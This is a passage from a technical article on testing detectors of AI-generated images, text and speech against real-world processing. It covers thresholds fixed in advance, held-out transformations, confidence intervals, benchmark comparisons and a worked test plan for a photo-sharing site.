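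Two-sided testing takes more computing, and it needs a rule for transformations that make it unclear whether content is human-made or generated. If a language model polishes a student's essay, the tester must decide beforehand whether the result still counts as human-written. Real processing may also affect the two classes differently. For example, X may shrink a large photograph but leave a small generated picture unchanged. The tester should therefore measure the false-positive rate and the detection rate separately for each transformation, and can later combine the results in the proportions that occur in practice.

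Testing single transformations is not enough, because people crop, edit, send and re-upload the same file. Testing sequences of transformations exposes interactions, such as the extra error that Mallet and colleagues found when sharpening followed denoising. Software can easily and repeatably produce thousands of these sequences, but it only imitates what platforms do. Real uploads include steps that outsiders don't know about, but they take longer to test, and the results go out of date when a platform changes its settings. A sensible compromise is to run most of the test on simulated sequences and send a smaller sample through the real services to check that the scores agree.

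Some types of processing should be left out of training entirely and used only for testing. A developer who trains on JPEG qualities from 60 to 95 and tests at 75 learns nothing about how the detector handles unfamiliar processing. Leaving out a single setting is little better, as the steganalysis results of Giboulot and colleagues show. For their Panasonic camera, changing the sharpening strength did little harm, but detectors trained on denoised images had a regret of 10 to 19 points on strongly sharpened ones. To test how a detector handles unfamiliar sharpening, the developer has to leave out every form of sharpening, just as the deepfake researchers leave out every version of Celeb-DF. This takes one training run for each family of processing left out, and if the developer later trains on everything, the released detector will differ from the tested one.

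### Scoring the results

The threshold must be fixed before anyone scores the test items. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) gives a simple rule that needs only human-made items. To allow a false-positive rate of ρ, the developer sorts the scores of n such items from lowest to highest and uses the score at position

j = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ρ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 5,000 photographs, the threshold for a 5% rate is the 4,751st score, and for a 1% rate the 4,951st. With fewer than 99 items, j is larger than n when ρ is 1%, and the rule sets the threshold at infinity, so the detector flags nothing.

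The rule's guarantee holds only if future items are statistically interchangeable with the sample. Processing breaks this condition, so developers should run the sample through the pipeline that most content will go through, then keep the same threshold when testing every other pipeline. They also need items known to be human-made. For text, this often means writing from before ChatGPT, which becomes less typical of current writing each year.

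A table that pairs each training source with each test source shows how much a detector could gain from better training. Shen and colleagues made one for four text collections. Each cell gives the share of machine texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | On MAGE | On FAID | On MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
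| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

Regret is the gap between a cell and the matched result in its column. For example, the detector trained on MIRAGE has a regret of 88 points on FAID but only 11 on IntelLabs. The detector trained on IntelLabs has a regret of 52 points on MIRAGE.

Some of these failures would not have shown up in AUROC. The detector trained on MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of FAID's machine texts. The detector trained on FAID had a slightly higher AUROC on IntelLabs, 0.949, and caught 83.2% of the machine texts there.

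These four collections differ in topic and language model. To isolate the effect of processing, a developer would run one collection through several pipelines and give each pipeline a row for training and a column for testing, as Giboulot and colleagues did with raw photographs. Ten pipelines require ten training runs and 100 tests. A school that buys a commercial detector cannot retrain it, so it can fill in only one row, which shows where the detector fails but not whether a better one is possible.

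Evaluations should also report results separately for each source, length and transformation. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares each generator with five photograph collections one at a time, so that a large collection doesn't mask a failure on a small one. It then averages the five AUROCs, which can still mask a failure, since four results of 0.99 and one of 0.54 average 0.90. In their image audit, Zhou and Wang recommend reporting every generator separately and checking, before setting any threshold, that generated pictures score higher than photographs for each family of generators.

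The worst result deserves the most attention, but it may be due to chance. Suppose a test has 100 combinations of source and transformation, with 1,000 human-made items in each, and the true false-positive rate is 1% everywhere. The worst combination will typically show a rate of about 1.8%. The tester should repeat that combination with new items before concluding that the detector has a problem there.

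Sample size matters more for estimating a false positive rate than for most other measurements, because false positives are rare. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the true rate when the observed rate is 1%.

| Human-made items tested | Items flagged | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A test needs at least 299 independent human-made items to show with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below 1%, even if the detector flags none of them. Twenty processed copies of one photograph don't count as twenty independent items, and ten essays by one student may not count as ten, because they may share the same quirks.

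The threshold is itself uncertain. Shill and Nandi set theirs for the RAID collection on 720 human texts, and only about seven scored above it. To calculate confidence intervals, they redrew the texts at random 1,000 times and set a new threshold each time. For the log-likelihood detector, which flagged 98% of human texts containing invisible characters, the interval ran from 87% to 100%.

### How existing tests compare

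*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that was the largest recent test of detectors on processed images. The organizers used 108,750 real images and 185,750 from 42 generators, and matched the two classes in size, shape and JPEG quality. They applied between one and five transformations in a row, drawn from 36 types and at random strengths, to real and generated images alike. The training images had 12 types of transformation and the final test 24, including JPEG AI and repeated compression. Some transformations were attempts to remove watermarks, so the contest did not measure ordinary processing alone.

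Of 511 registered participants, 20 teams submitted valid final entries. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the two test sets.

| Team | Untouched images | Transformed images |
|---|---|---|
| MICV | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| Ant International | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | 0.979 | 0.925 |
| Shallow Real | 0.995 | 0.834 |

Shallow Real nearly matched the winners on untouched images but came ninth on transformed ones. Both leading teams relied on size and variety. MICV, from Ant Group, averaged the results of two groups of networks containing six DINOv3 models in total. It trained them on millions of images, some from commercial generators, and applied increasingly severe combinations of damage during training. Ant International combined two DINOv3 models totaling 14 billion parameters, one specializing in high resolution and the other in robustness. Its system processed about two images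 a second on a high-end graphics processor, which would be expensive for a platform with millions of uploads.

The contest meets most of the requirements for preparing test items, but it does not test thresholds because it ranked entries by AUROC alone. Under the bell-curve model, an AUROC of 0.997 corresponds to catching about 95% of generated images at a 1% false-positive rate, and 0.972 to catching about 65%. These detection rates assume that the operator resets the threshold for transformed images.

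The test sets were also too small to support a claim about a 1% false-positive rate. Each contained 2,500 images, about half of them real, and the organizers transformed half of the real ones. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about six of those roughly 625 images. The test conditions were also only partly unfamiliar to the teams. MICV trained on pictures from recent commercial generators similar to those in the final test, and TeleAI-TeleGuard added three kinds of damage to its training after inspecting the validation images.

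In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li and colleagues introduced AIGIBench, which compares 11 detectors trained on the same images. They retrained each detector twice, once on 72,000 images from the generator ProGAN and once on 144,000 from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then tested the detectors on unfamiliar generators and damaged images, examined the effect of changing the training images, and compared cropping with resizing.

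The benchmark's most useful feature is that it reports accuracy on real and generated images separately, because similar overall accuracies can hide very different false-positive rates. On one set of generated faces, DFFreq and CLIPDetection had overall accuracies of about 73% and 70%, but DFFreq wrongly flagged 10% of the real images, while CLIPDetection flagged 52%.

Compression, noise and resampling made most detectors in AIGIBench miss many more generated images, but the detectors stayed accurate on real ones. In *REALIS*, false alarms caused most of the damage instead. The direction of the error therefore depends on the data and detectors, so a test has to measure both missed fakes and false alarms. AIGIBench's social media pictures are a weaker test of processing because the real and generated images have different upload histories. The fakes come from X, Facebook and Reddit, while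 the real images come from three standard photograph collections.

In 2026, two groups independently proposed measures called Cross-AUC to show whether a detector's scores are comparable across data sets. Luo, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection*, compare the real items of one data set with the fakes of another. For K data sets, with R_i the real items of data set i and F_j the fakes of data set j, they calculate

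Cross-AUC = (1 / K(K − 1)) × the sum of AUROC(R_i, F_j) over all pairs with i ≠ j.

Suppose one data set has the original scores of the bell-curve model and processing has raised all the scores in another by 1. Within each data set, the AUROC is 0.98. Comparing the raised real items with the original fakes gives 0.92, and comparing the original real items with the raised fakes gives nearly 1.00. The average of these two cross-comparisons is 0.96, only slightly below 0.98, because the shift lowers one AUROC and raises the other.

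The same thing happened with real detectors. Luo and colleagues tested ten on five data sets, and for nine the average Cross-AUC was within 0.01 of the ordinary average. For the tenth, Forensics Adapter, the average fell only from 0.905 to 0.881. But its Cross-AUC between Celeb-DF-v1 and DFDCP was 0.980 in one direction and 0.665 in the other, which under the bell-curve model implies that the scores of the two sets were a little over one standard deviation apart. The minimum is therefore more informative than the average, and Luo and colleagues report both.

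*When AUC Misleads* (Nguyen, Radoi et al., 2026) defines its version of Cross-AUC by combining the average AUROC with the earth mover's distance between the scores of real and fake items. In the example where real items score 0.8 and fakes 0.9, that distance is only 0.1. If real items scored 0.1 instead, it would be 0.8, and a moderate shift would be much less likely to push either class past a threshold of 0.5. On seven data sets, the ordinary average AUROC consistently overestimated performance on the combined data, and this version of Cross-AUC was closer to the true value. Because two measures share the name, a reported Cross-AUC means little without its definition. Neither measure gives the false-positive rate at the threshold an operator will use.

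### Two objections

No list of pipelines can be complete. Twelve operations can form 1,320 different sequences of three, even if each operation has only one setting and appears at most once in a sequence. New phones, codecs and editing programs add more pipelines every year. A detector that passes the tests may still fail on processing that the testers didn't include.

The test is still worth running because it can find serious failures, even if it cannot rule out all of them. It doesn't need to cover every sequence, since Abecidan and colleagues found in steganalysis that a few well-chosen pipelines can represent many similar ones. Testers can concentrate on the sequences that most of their users' content goes through, and use the transformation families left out of training to estimate how an unexpected sequence might affect the detector. They have to treat that estimate as optimistic because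 they chose the left-out families themselves.

Researchers also have a good reason to choose the best threshold for each test. Two detectors may separate the classes equally well but scale their scores differently, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 would then arbitrarily favour one of them. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* supports this argument, since adding one correction to a detector's output substantially improved its accuracy on unfamiliar generators. Similarly, a deepfake video detector in *Beyond Frame-Level Accuracy* (2026) kept a moderate AUROC on new data while its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 collapsed.

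Resetting the threshold is therefore fair for comparing methods, but it gives a misleading forecast of performance in use, because the operator would need to know that the scores had moved and by how much. In their speech audit, Zhou and Wang tested seven ways to correct a detector with unlabelled recordings. They prove that any correction that rescales the scores without changing their order, as three of the seven do, leaves the equal error rate unchanged. Such a correction can help only by moving scores relative to the threshold.

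One correction treated the highest-scoring quarter of the recordings as genuine and the lowest-scoring quarter as fake, and used the two groups to find a new threshold. On the In-the-Wild collection, it reduced the share of genuine speech that the detector rejected from 78.7% to 47.3%. On a second collection, where 96% of the recordings were fake, both quarters were almost entirely fakes, and the corrected detector accepted every fake. No correction helped on both collections.

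Reporting results at both the best threshold and the frozen threshold resolves most of the disagreement. The first result shows how well the detector separates the classes, and the second shows how it would perform if nobody intervened. The difference between them is the most performance that recalibration could recover.

### A worked test plan

Suppose a photo-sharing site wants to label generated pictures automatically. It aims for a false-positive rate of 1% and will accept at most 2% for any common type of processing. The numbers below are invented. The same plan would work for text or speech, with different processing steps.

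1. The site collects 10,000 photographs directly from the cameras of people who agree to take part. It uses 5,000 to set the threshold and 5,000 for testing, with no photographer in both groups. It also makes 5,000 pictures with five generators, from written descriptions of the test photographs, and matches their size and first JPEG save to the photographs.
2. It chooses four pipelines: the site's own resizing and compression; editing on a phone followed by the site's processing; a messaging app followed by the site's processing; and JPEG AI followed by the site's processing. The developers keep the messaging app and JPEG AI out of training.
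3. It runs the 5,000 calibration photographs through the site's own processing and uses the 4,951st score as the threshold. Nobody changes this threshold during the test.
4. It passes the test photographs and generated pictures through all four pipelines. The results are broken down by camera, generator and picture size as well.

The detector passes if, in every pipeline, it flags at most 83 of the 5,000 photographs and catches at least 60% of the generated pictures. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 2% would flag 83 or fewer photographs less than 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 1% would almost always stay within that limit.

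| Pipeline | Photographs flagged | Generated pictures caught | AUROC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site processing only | 52 (1.0%) | 78% | 0.99 | Pass |
| Phone editing, then site | 61 (1.2%) | 74% | 0.98 | Pass |
| Messaging app, then site | 44 (0.9%) | 41% | 0.93 | Fail |
| JPEG AI, then site | 460 (9.2%) | 95% | 0.98 | Fail |

The two failures need different responses. JPEG AI shifts the scores but hardly changes the AUROC, so the scores still separate the classes. The site could therefore use a higher threshold for JPEG AI files, but this would not protect photographs converted from JPEG AI to another format before upload. Raising the threshold for all files would protect those photographs too, but it would cut the detection rate for ordinary uploads from 78% to about 41%.

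The AUROC has fallen on pictures sent through the messaging app, so a new threshold would not be enough. The developers train a second detector on pictures that have been through the app, and it catches 72%. The regret is therefore 31 points, so they add such pictures to the training data. The detector will then be familiar with the app's processing, so they will hold out a different kind of processing for the next test.

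Because the developers have now adjusted the detector to the test results, the site needs a second, unused set of photographs and generated pictures for the final decision. If the detector still fails on one pipeline, the site can release it for the others and send unlabeled pictures from the failing pipeline to human reviewers.

After release, the site's staff test the detector each month on 1,000 new photographs, taken with current phones and uploaded in the usual ways. They investigate if it flags 20 or more, because that would happen only about once in 300 months if the false-positive rate were still 1%. This check would almost certainly detect a rise to 9% in the first month, but it would detect a rise to 2% only about half the time in a given month, so the site also adds up the results over several months.

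The share of uploads that the detector flags is a useful second signal, although a rise may only mean that users are posting more generated pictures. Appeals can reveal problems that the monthly sample misses, though people who appeal are not a random sample of those wrongly flagged. The site repeats the full test whenever it changes its own compression, a major phone maker changes its camera software, or a widely used generator or file format appears. It suspends automatic labels for the affected pictures until the new results are in.
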